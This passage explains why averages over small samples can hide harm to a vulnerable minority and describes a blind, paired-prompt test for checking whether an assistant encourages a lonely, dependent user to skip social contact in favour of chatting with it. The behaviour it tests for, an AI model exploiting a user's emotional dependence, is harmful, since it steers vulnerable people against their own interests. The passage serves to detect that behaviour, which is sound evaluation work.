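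Even 690 users would include only about 14 from a vulnerable group that makes up 2% of the population, so averages could easily hide harm to that group, as in the 2024 simulation. A reader with no budget for volunteers can look for such harm by sending an assistant the same request in two separate conversations, changing only the description of the user. One version might describe an independent person with close friends, and the other a lonely person who trusts the assistant more than anyone. The reader repeats this with a few hundred requests, such as asking whether to skip a friend's party and stay in to chat with the assistant. Somebody who can't see the descriptions then marks each reply as encouraging or discouraging the harmful choice. If the assistant regularly advised the lonely user to stay in and the other user to go, it would be exploiting the lonely user's dependence, which it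 ought to guard against. A gentler tone towards the lonely user would be no cause for concern.
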